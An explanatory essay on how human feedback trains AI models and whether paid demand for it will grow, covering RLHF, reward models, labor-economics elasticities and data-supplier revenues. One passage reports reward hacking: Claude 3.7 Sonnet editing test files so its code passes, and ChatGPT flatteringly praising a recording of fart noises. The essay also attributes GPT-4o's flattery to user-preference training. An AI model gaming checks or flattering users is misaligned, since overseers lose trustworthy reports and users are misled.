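# Will demand for human feedback rise or fall as AI models grow more capable?

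## How human judgments are used to train AI models

Human feedback is any judgment, demonstration, correction or grading criterion that a person supplies to train or test an AI model. The companies that build chatbots and coding assistants buy it from contractors and also collect it from their users. They need it because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a language model only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. A model with only this training can continue a web page, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions or follow instructions.

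*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example in which two OpenAI models were asked what a list named C was for in a few lines of code. GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, produced only four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D. A model of the same size, further trained on human feedback, explained the list's purpose almost correctly.

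This further training is called post-training, and it covers whatever follows pretraining and shapes how a model behaves and performs tasks. The best-known recipe has three steps. First, people write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Second, people compare several of the model's own answers and say which is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these preference judgments to score any answer. Third, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Learning from scores is called reinforcement learning (RL), and the whole recipe is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.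 In *Jev CEO*, a conference talk, Almeida (2026), one of the OpenAI researchers behind the 2022 work, estimates that roughly all use of language models today involves models trained this way.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models began as a way to reduce the human labor needed for reinforcement learning, which can take thousands of hours of trial and error. Paying people to watch and score all of it would be too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a tiny part and trained a neural network to score the rest. They tested the method on simulated robots and on programs that played old Atari video games without access to the games' own points. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened, taking three to five seconds on average.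 The network learned to predict these choices, and the robot or game-playing program was trained using the network's scores.

On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a racing game, but never cleared the first level of Qbert, where short clips confused the judges. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

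The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior for which they had no scoring formula. They could recognize a backflip even though none of them could have demonstrated one with the robot's body. Lambert treats it as a core intuition behind preference data that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Imitation is also limited by what one can call the human-quality ceiling, the highest quality of training data that developers can get from human experts and their work.

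To turn choices into scores, the method uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. Under the formula, the score gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds.

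Suppose people prefer A to B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 60 of 100. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the gaps in score are ln 4, about 1.4, and ln 1.5, about 0.4. If B is set at zero, A scores 1.4 and C scores −0.4. The gap between A and C is therefore 1.8, which predicts that people would prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

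A real reward model is a network that reads the text of an answer, so it can also score answers to prompts that no person has seen. Training adjusts it to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, by minimizing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each choice. If a labeler now prefers A to C, as the model expects, the penalty is 0.15 and the scores barely move. If the labeler prefers C, the penalty is 1.95 and the push on the gap between the two scores is six times as strong. A judgment that the reward model could already predict therefore adds little to its training. Christiano and colleagues tried to use a similar idea by showing people the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

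The researchers estimated that the reward model had cut the need for human input roughly a thousandfold. A person who compared 5,500 pairs of Atari clips saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run. That is about 0.5%, consistent with the paper's claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's behavior (the abstract of the conference version by Christiano and colleagues gives about 0.1%). The researchers also estimated that a training run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

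In one experiment in the same paper, a program stood in for the contractors and picked whichever clip had the higher true score. When all of its comparisons came from the start of training, the AI playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The early comparisons covered only beginner-level play, so the reward model had no examples of better play to learn from. Collecting new comparisons during training fixed this.

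### InstructGPT

Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. To screen applicants, the researchers labeled a set of answers themselves and measured how often each applicant agreed with them. They set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, both for ranking answers and for spotting sensitive content. A gold label is an answer or grade that developers trust enough to measure other graders against.

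| Step | Prompts for training | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | a written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | no labels |

The demonstrations were small pieces of work. For prompts that contractors wrote themselves, answers averaged 38 tokens (words or parts of words), or a sentence or two. Ouyang and colleagues often built several training examples from a single instruction.

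Having contractors rank several answers at once produced more comparisons for the time they spent. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. Where two contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. A reward model predicted contractors' choices about 72% of the time if it had been trained on their judgments, and 70% of the time if it had not. The reward model was therefore roughly as good a guide to one contractor's opinion as another contractor was, but this is a modest standard, because contractors disagreed about which answer was better more than a quarter of the time.

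In the third step the model wrote 256,000 answers and the reward model scored every one. The quantity that training pushed up was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The second term is a fine for drifting away from that starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.02, an answer that has become a thousand times more likely loses about 0.14 from its score. The researchers added the fine because a reward model is only an approximation, and a model that trains against it for long enough can find answers that score well and are bad. (Their main version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, to protect older skills.)

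Labelers preferred the answers of the full-size InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The reinforcement learning used under 2% of the computing that GPT-3's pretraining had taken. The labelers' judgments of these answers were also human feedback, used for testing. They came from a particular group of people working from instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote, and Ouyang and colleagues claim only that InstructGPT fits that group's preferences.

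Reward models still become outdated as the model being trained changes, as in Pong. Lambert describes a working assumption that preference data helps most when it compares answers from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because each model has its own writing style. Meta gathered such data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

### Scores from other sources

The score in reinforcement learning can come from something other than a model of human preferences. AI feedback is a judgment, demonstration, correction or criterion produced by an AI model instead of a person. In the simplest case, a model picks one of two answers, and its choice is used in training in place of a contractor's. Lambert says that many teams new to the field rely on AI feedback, and that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is not public.

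A verifiable reward is a training score that an automatic check computes, such as a unit test (a small program that tests whether a piece of code works) or a comparison with a known answer. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. A few lines of code can check whether the poem follows this rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes the usual procedure for mathematics and code. The model makes between a few and hundreds of attempts at each question, the check scores them all, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. For longer work, developers build reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

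Writing, strategy and much of medicine have no such check. In these fields, developers often use a rubric, a written list of criteria, frequently with points attached, that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, and a model applies them. Like a reward model, a rubric saves human work, because a physician writes a criterion once and a machine can apply it to any number of answers.

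Any of these scores can be subject to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, sometimes edited the test file so that its code would pass. Scores based on human preferences can be hacked too, because an answer can look right without being right. Almeida describes a user who sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises as their own music, which ChatGPT praised as eerie and atmospheric.

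### What people supply in 2026

Human feedback now takes many more forms than the answers and rankings of 2022.

- Demonstrations remain in use, but they carry less of the load than in early post-training, when Lambert says carefully written human answers did much of the work.
- Comparisons usually come on a scale, for instance five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce this to a plain A or B before training.
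- Rubrics increasingly come from specialists. Patel and AJ report that AI companies recruit people with doctorates in science and engineering to write them.
- Tasks for RL environments need a goal, a setting and some way to score the result. A good one is hard to find because it must be difficult for the current model without being out of reach. One stage in the training of Alibaba's Qwen 3 used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers, after heavy filtering for exactly this; Patel and AJ believe the next stage used far more.
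- Test questions measure a finished model, and developers try to keep them out of its training data.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail, for example by coaxing it into dangerous advice. Ouyang and colleagues proposed feeding the failures that labelers find back into training.
- Users' ratings arrive through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or when an app shows two answers and asks which is better. Image generators such as Midjourney learn from which picture a user selects. These ratings cost little, and they carry users' weaknesses with them: Patel and AJ attribute the flattering manner of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on user preferences.

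All of this assumes that a person can tell good work from bad. Ouyang and colleagues already questioned this for summaries of whole books, which a judge cannot fairly assess without reading the book. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided. For instance, one model can summarize the chapters so that a person can check another model's summary of the whole book.

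## What it means for demand to rise or fall

Comparing two Atari clips takes a person a few seconds, while checking an AI-written summary of a book might take an afternoon. A developer that gave up clip comparisons for book summaries could buy a tenth as many judgments and still pay for far more hours of work. Whether its demand for human feedback rose or fell depends on the measure, and at least five measures are reasonable:

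- the number of judgments people supply (a demonstration or a rubric has to count as one judgment here, which is a little awkward);
- the hours they work;
- the money developers spend, including whatever platforms and data companies keep for themselves;
- pay per hour;
- the share of the cost of building a model that goes to human feedback.

One equation connects the first four:

$$\text{spending} = \text{skills trained} \times \text{judgments per skill} \times \text{hours per judgment} \times \text{hourly pay}$$

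A skill is anything that a developer trains or tests separately, such as summarizing news or reviewing contracts. Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of judgments, and multiplying the first three gives the number of hours. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used on its own to forecast spending. Anyone who forecasts a fall in spending has to say which term will shrink and by how much.

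*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, gives figures for a single skill. People labeled 5,000 comments at £9 an hour, or about $12. Wages came to £234, which implies 26 paid hours and about 19 seconds per comment. A platform fee brought the total to $416, or 8.3 cents a label. The buyer therefore paid $16 for each hour of work, while the worker earned $12, so "hourly pay" must mean the buyer's price for the two sides of the equation to match.

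### An invented example

Suppose a developer used to teach its models ten simple skills and now teaches them a hundred difficult ones. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 10 | 100 | × 10 |
| Judgments per skill | 50,000 | 500 | ÷ 100 |
| Time per judgment | 3 minutes | 4 hours | × 80 |
| Hourly pay | $15 | $100 | × 6.7 |
| Total judgments | 500,000 | 50,000 | down 90% |
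| Total hours | 25,000 | 200,000 | × 8 |
| Spending | $375,000 | $20 million | × 53 |
| Total cost of the model | $10 million | $2 billion | × 200 |
| Human feedback's share of cost | 3.75% | 1% | down 73% |

In this case, demand would fall sharply if measured by the number of judgments but rise sharply if measured by sales of expert labor. Human feedback would also make up a shrinking share of the developer's much larger budget.

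Pay can rise without any worker getting a raise. In the example, it rises almost sevenfold, but the developer may have stopped hiring people at $15 and started hiring different people at $100. Detecting a real raise would require tracking pay for the same task over time.

Hours can also mislead when few people can do the work. *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run* (Hamermesh, 1984), a survey of the economics of hiring, describes two extremes. A change in demand alters the number of people employed if employers can hire as many as they like at the going wage, and alters the wage if the number of workers is fixed. Simple labeling is presumably close to the first extreme. Grading by specialists in a small branch of surgery is close to the second, at least for the several years it takes to train more surgeons. The number of expert hours could therefore stay flat even when demand has risen a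 lot.

The cost share is probably the worst measured of the five, since neither part of the fraction is well known. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found only "minimal existing estimates" of what AI companies spend on data. For total cost, it cites an estimate that final training runs used just 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. If the $2 billion in the example were all spent on research and development computing, human feedback would be 1% of the total but 10% of the cost of the final runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training that year, which would make training three-quarters of the two combined. Either one figure is badly off or the two estimates define research and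 training very differently.

Counting unpaid work would change the ratio again. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would have cost to pay for the labor behind the training data of 64 language models. The developers paid for almost none of that labor. For every model, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much. Most of this data is ordinary writing, not human feedback.

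### Substitution and scale

Cheaper AI feedback need not reduce demand for human feedback, because developers want judgments only as a means of producing evaluated output, meaning model behavior that people or machines have trained and checked to a certain standard. Economists call this derived demand because it exists only as a result of demand for the thing that the input helps to make.

A fall in the price of AI feedback affects demand for human feedback in two ways. Through the substitution effect, developers use AI for some judgments that people used to make. Through the scale effect, evaluated output becomes cheaper, so developers want more of it, and some of the extra work goes to people. Suppose an AI grader takes over the easy questions about contracts for a legal product. Some lawyers lose grading work, but the developer might now find it worthwhile to build the product for thirty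 more countries, each with hard questions that only a local lawyer can grade.

The Hicks-Marshall rule, named after the economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall, says which effect is larger. It uses two numbers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which developers raise the ratio of AI to human feedback when AI feedback becomes 1% cheaper relative to human feedback and output stays the same. The price elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which they increase their purchases of evaluated output when its price falls by 1%. If $v$ is AI's share of the cost of evaluation, then in Hamermesh's version of the rule

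$$\frac{\%\text{ change in human feedback}}{\%\text{ change in the price of AI feedback}} = v\,(\sigma - \eta)$$

This ratio is called the cross-elasticity. When σ is larger than η, the ratio is positive, so demand for human feedback falls as AI feedback gets cheaper. When η is larger, demand for human feedback rises instead.

Suppose the price of AI feedback falls by 10% and AI makes up half the cost of evaluation. Evaluated output becomes 5% cheaper. If η is 1, developers buy 5% more of it. If σ is 2, they also raise the ratio of AI to human feedback by 20%. Because the cost shares are equal, half of this shift comes from using more AI feedback and half from using less human feedback, so human feedback per unit of output falls by 10%. Total demand for human feedback therefore falls by about 5%.

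Now suppose σ is 0.5 and η is 1.5. Developers buy 7.5% more output. The ratio shifts by only 5%, which cuts human feedback per unit of output by 2.5%, so total demand for human feedback rises by about 5%.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole occupations. Its example of an intermediate case (σ = 1) is a newsletter that AI writes and people then edit and check for errors.

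The rule works best for small price changes. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, point out that Hicks treated cost shares as constant, which is only right when σ is 1. Their corrected equation lets the shares change. Suppose AI feedback becomes 90% cheaper. With σ at 2 and η at 1, human feedback falls by 82% and AI's share of the cost rises from 50% to 91%. With σ at 0.5 and η at 1.5, human feedback rises by 131% and AI's share falls to 24%. In the second case, human feedback would only quadruple even if AI feedback were free, because people would then account for the whole cost and there would be no more savings to pass on. So if people and AI are hard to substitute (σ below 1), cheaper AI can raise demand for people only up to a limit.

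### What is known about the two numbers

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of σ for feedback, and it is unlikely to be a single number. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared models trained on equal budgets of human and AI preference data. It priced a human judgment at $1.30 and an AI one at one to two cents, including the cost of generating the conversation. At every budget up to $1,000, AI data did at least as well as human data. With a human budget of $13,000, human data beat the best AI result on general helpfulness for two of three models, but for none of them on summarization. How well one kind of feedback replaces the other therefore depends on the task and on how much the developer has already bought.

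Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for a related pair of inputs, computing power and researchers' labor, using 27 yearly observations from four AI companies. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and roughly zero when they counted the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. In other words, the two inputs are either easy to substitute or almost impossible to substitute. (They treat 1 as the dividing line for σ. That matches the Hicks-Marshall rule only when η is also 1.)

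The closest evidence on η concerns the use of language models in general. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run price elasticities just above 1. Part of that response is buyers switching between sellers, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. Newer data also suggest a lower elasticity. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the price American businesses actually pay for AI text fell about 41% between March and September. If the elasticity were above 1, spending should rise as prices fall, but the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. However, that drop covers only one month, and businesses were also moving to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no model becomes cheaper. None of these data measure demand for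 evaluated output, which might respond quite differently.

Even with good estimates, the rule would leave a lot out. It has only two inputs, but developers can also use automatic checks. It depends on buyers being able to get more of either input without driving up its price, which is doubtful for scarce experts. AI feedback gets cheaper in the rule but doesn't otherwise change, while in practice the AI judge also improves. A better judge may raise σ on old tasks. Better models may also make new products possible, which would increase the demand for evaluated output at any given price.

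### Demand and need

Demand is the amount of human feedback that developers buy. It may differ from need, which is the amount of human judgment it would take to meet some standard, such as that a medical chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an hour of expert checking costs $100 and, on average, saves the developer $60 in refunds and lawsuits and spares other people $500 worth of harm. The hour brings $560 in total benefits, but the developer loses $40 by buying it. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *No Last Mile* that a private buyer may invest too little because it ignores the benefits to other companies using the same underlying model. They mention "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates, so they probably have a stake in this market, but their argument is standard economics and does not depend on that data.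 Developers can also buy more judgments than are worth their total cost, if they buy them mainly to climb a leaderboard.

Arguments that people will always be needed often leave open how much work there will be. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) starts from the number of ways to label a set of examples. With two possible labels and 100 examples there are 2<sup>100</sup> ways, more than a million trillion trillion, and no realistic computer could train and test a model on each. The paper argues that someone must therefore supply a trusted set of labels first, which generative models can then extend to far more examples as "label amplifiers". This is right about blind search, but pretrained models don't search blindly, and Makrehchi allows that the trusted labels could be merely "human-grade", so they might not have to come from people. Even if people had to supply them all,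 and new ones whenever the task changed, the total could be so small that hours of human work fell by 99%.

### Free clicks, salaried readers and reusable rubrics

Free ratings from users can far outnumber paid judgments. If 20 million users each clicked a thumbs-up button once in a year, and each click took two seconds, they would supply 400 times as many judgments as the paid workers in the later stage of the invented example, in about 11,000 hours and for no pay. A count of judgments should therefore separate free ones from paid ones. Otherwise the total could rise sharply while paid work disappeared, perhaps because free clicks had replaced it. Prices can also mislead. One of the human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tested came from existing Reddit data, but they priced it at $1.30 per judgment to estimate what a developer would pay to collect something similar. That price suits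 their comparison but is a poor guide to what anyone earned.

A salaried researcher who reads transcripts of a model's conversations and marks the bad ones is also supplying human feedback, though the work isn't invoiced. In *Human or Synthetic?*, for example, two of the researchers each judged 100 pairs of answers to check their AI judge. Across a large company, the amount of such work could be substantial. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers spent 5% of their time reading and judging outputs (a guess to show the scale), that time would account for about 1.7% of the total cost, more than the whole share for human feedback in the later stage of the example. A developer that moved this work from contractors to its own staff would appear to be buying less human feedback while using just as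 much.

The hardest case is an expert who is paid $400 to spend four hours writing a rubric, which a model then uses to grade a million answers. The rubric is human feedback and the grades are AI feedback, so the human part is one contribution that took four hours and cost 0.04 cents per grade. A developer can double the number of answers graded without any more of the expert's time, whereas the Hicks-Marshall rule assumes that doubling output at unchanged prices takes twice as much of every input. Ansari and colleagues call such work partially nonrival, meaning that using it once leaves it available to use again. It can still go out of date when models or standards change, and in their model of the economy the need to update it never ends. Demand for people who write rubrics should therefore depend on how many skills developers want to train and how quickly old rubrics stop working, and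 hardly at all on how many answers the models grade.

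## What AI developers buy and what they pay for it

In 2020 the typical supplier in this market sold huge numbers of small judgments. Appen, an Australian company that paid crowds of people to label data, was worth more than $4.3 billion that August. By December 2025 it was worth less than $130 million, a fall of 97%, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature in The Verge that month. Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon had together supplied 80% of Appen's revenue. When Google ended its contracts in early 2024, Appen lost business worth $82.8 million a year, or about 30% of its 2023 revenue.

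Other companies have also pulled back from simple labeling. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 of the generalist "tutors" who labeled data for its chatbot, and said it would hire many more specialists. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, its crowd-work site, and two related services to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

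Appen's customers could have moved the same work to other suppliers, so none of this proves that developers now buy fewer simple judgments. Prolific, a British platform, began by recruiting people for academic studies and now also sells their time to AI developers. Only 30% of its participants are experts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Yet Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, an outside estimate, puts Prolific's annualized revenue at about $350 million in April 2026. Edwin Chen, who runs the data company Surge AI, told The Verge that developers keep buying the old kinds of data as they add new ones.

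The new suppliers have grown through expert work. In early 2024 Scale AI, then the best-known labeling company, asked a young recruiting company called Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others wanted to teach their chatbots to program. Mercor soon bypassed Scale and sold directly to AI developers. Turing, a staffing agency, had moved into training data in 2022 after OpenAI approached it, and Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, followed in 2025. Suppliers told The Verge that software engineering was the largest field, followed by finance and consulting.

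No developer publishes a count of the judgments it buys. People in the industry told The Verge that developers order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run, and that one rubric often takes ten hours or more. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours of skilled work. Contractors had earlier supplied at least 200,000 comparisons for InstructGPT. So the number of judgments may not have changed much, but the hours spent on them have clearly gone up.

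### Gross revenue, net revenue and run rate

Suppliers' revenue is the best public evidence on spending, but "revenue" can mean several things. Gross revenue is everything customers pay. In this industry, net revenue means what the supplier keeps after paying its contractors. A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company's run rate is usually higher than its revenue in any year so far.

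The Information, a technology news site, saw documents that put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That implies about $360 million for 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, gives the 70% as growth over the first half of 2025. This can't be right, because Mercor would have needed to earn $60 million a month in that period. In September 2025 it was celebrating an annual run rate of $500 million, which is about $42 million a month.

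About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from OpenAI, Anthropic and other makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built.

Mercor's annual run rate in June was $2 billion, 茄子 reports. That implies revenue of about $167 million in June, compared with an average of $89 million a month from January to May. Either sales rose sharply in late spring or June was an unusually good month. Doubling revenue for the first half of the year gives a more cautious estimate of $1.2 billion a year.

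Contractors receive about two-thirds of this money. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If the forecast is right, contractors will receive at most 44 cents of each dollar that customers spend in 2030, compared with about 67 cents now. Customers could then spend 50% more with Mercor without contractors receiving any more money.

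Handshake has grown even faster. The Information reports that its gross run rate from AI training rose to nearly $1 billion in 2026, from $550 million in January and between $5 million and $10 million a year earlier. Experts receive 60% to 70% of the money, which leaves Handshake about $300 million, according to *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), from the Chinese business-news site Huxiu. The Verge put Handshake's run rate at just over $150 million in November 2025, two months before the $550 million figure. The November figure may have been net, since $550 million gross would be $165 million net if experts received 70%.

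| Supplier | Period | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | year's revenue | *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge AI | 2024 | over $1 billion | year's revenue | *Feeding the machine* |
| Mercor | September 2025 | $500 million | run rate | *Feeding the machine* |
| Mercor | first half of 2026 | $614 million | six months' gross revenue | The Information |
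| Mercor | June 2026 | $2 billion | run rate | 茄子 |
| Handshake (AI training) | January 2026 | $550 million | gross run rate | The Information |
| Handshake (AI training) | later in 2026 | nearly $1 billion | gross run rate | The Information |
| Prolific | April 2026 | about $350 million | run rate, outside estimate | Sacra |

### How much of the growth is new demand?

Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* estimates that Handshake's AI business had a run rate of about $80 million in August 2025. Mercor's was $500 million, so the two companies' combined run rate was less than $600 million. By mid-2026 it was about $3 billion, a fivefold increase, but some of that growth came from business that Scale lost.

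In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Other developers worried that a company nearly half-owned by a rival would learn what they were working on. Google planned to leave, according to a Reuters report cited by Buteau in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Lord, Handshake's chief executive, saw demand triple overnight. Scale went through several rounds of layoffs, but it told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since the deal, and it reportedly expected revenue of $2 billion for 2025. So overall demand probably grew, in addition to customers switching suppliers.

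Some of the growth may also come from work that developers used to do in-house. For example, judgments by xAI's own tutors didn't count toward any supplier's revenue, but the same judgments would if xAI bought them from Mercor.

More developers are buying, too. Mercor's customers now include newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. In the first half of 2026, about $55 million, or 9% of its revenue, came from customers other than foundation-model makers. The company expects foundation-model makers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with most of the rest coming from AI startups and large businesses that want to test or adapt models for their own use. It also plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

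Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). He was announcing a new investment at the time, so he had a strong incentive to say this. Even if Mercor's forecasts come true, that wouldn't show whether better models need more human feedback, because total purchases can rise while each developer buys less. Purchases per developer over time would be more useful evidence, but nobody outside these companies seems to have that data.

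Data suppliers' recent valuations reflect what investors expect and are only weak evidence of what developers need. Mercor's November 2026 funding round valued it at $20 billion, which is ten times its June revenue run rate and about thirty times the third of that revenue that doesn't go to contractors. Snorkel AI, another supplier, was valued at $3.5 billion in September, according to Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026). UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly in talks at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

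Easy money might also have made developers careless buyers. The Information reports that individual research teams often sign their own data contracts, worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and that Anthropic and others have tried many startups. A new supplier can therefore reach a run rate of $10 million fairly quickly, even if nobody buys from it twice. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on their purchases by comparing models trained with and without a dataset, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was messy, so presumably some of what they bought before was worth very little.

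Still, at least one of the largest buyers doesn't depend entirely on investors' money. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. If funding became scarce, the smaller developers and their suppliers would probably suffer first.

### OpenAI's two forecasts

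OpenAI has made at least two forecasts of its data costs, and they point in opposite directions.

In the earlier forecast, costs fall from $500 million a year to $200 million towards the end of the decade. These figures come from PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, which relies on reporting by The Information. The forecast probably dates from October 2024. PC Gamer gives OpenAI's revenue in the starting year as about $4 billion, which fits 2024 much better than 2025.

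The later forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025, has costs rising from about $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030, or roughly 52% a year. Its figure for the end of the decade is forty times that of the earlier forecast.

The two forecasts cover different things. The earlier one is for acquiring training data, which might include licenses for news archives and other existing text. The later one covers RL environments and payments to experts, and part of an environment's cost is ordinary programming. Neither is a forecast for human feedback alone, and in principle payments to people could stay flat while environments account for all the growth.

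A change in training methods initially seems the more likely explanation. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed that reinforcement learning worked very well in mathematics and code, and developers then wanted tasks and rubrics for other fields. If that is right, OpenAI expected to need less data and changed its mind within about a year. It could do so again, and the press does not seem to have reported a revised forecast from 2026.

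According to the same September 2025 report, Anthropic's leaders discussed spending $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic's actual spending may have differed.

These figures make one popular estimate of spending on data look high. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge that AI companies were spending more than $10 billion on data in 2025, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority. That would be nearly $2 billion each, but OpenAI, surely one of the five, expected to spend about half that. Scale's expected revenue for 2025, Mercor's implied revenue for 2025 and Surge's revenue for 2024 add up to only about $3.4 billion. Smaller suppliers and Surge's growth since 2024 would explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

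### Data and computing

In its earlier forecast, OpenAI planned to spend $200 billion through the end of the decade, 60% to 80% of it on computing to train and run models. If data costs fell steadily from $500 million in 2024 to $200 million in 2030, they would total about $2.5 billion, which is 1.2% of all planned spending and 1.5% to 2% of the spending on computing.

The comparison is rougher for Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and none of the ten main takeaways from the filing is about the cost of data. If we guess that the commitments are spread over ten years, they come to $80 billion a year, and a $1 billion budget for environments would be a little over 1% of that.

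Computing for post-training has become expensive. Post-training took a very small share of the total computing for InstructGPT, but leading teams now use about as much for it as for pretraining, according to Huxiu. This tends to reduce the share of costs that goes to people. But in its later forecast, OpenAI expects data costs to grow by 52% a year, so data's share would fall only if the company's other costs grew faster.

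When the share is this small, developers have little reason to economize on human feedback. Under the earlier forecast, halving its data bill would have saved OpenAI about as much as cutting its computing costs by 1%. A developer that thinks human judgments improve its models even slightly will probably keep buying them, even if AI feedback is far cheaper.

### Pay

Nobody seems to survey pay in this market. The available figures come from job advertisements, company websites, executives and individual workers, and many of the advertised rates are maximums.

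- **General work.** A Prolific advertisement for AI trainers offers up to $25 an hour. Surge paid around $30, according to The Verge. One worker who records her voice to train AI told Gazetteer SF that the standard rate had dropped to about $25.
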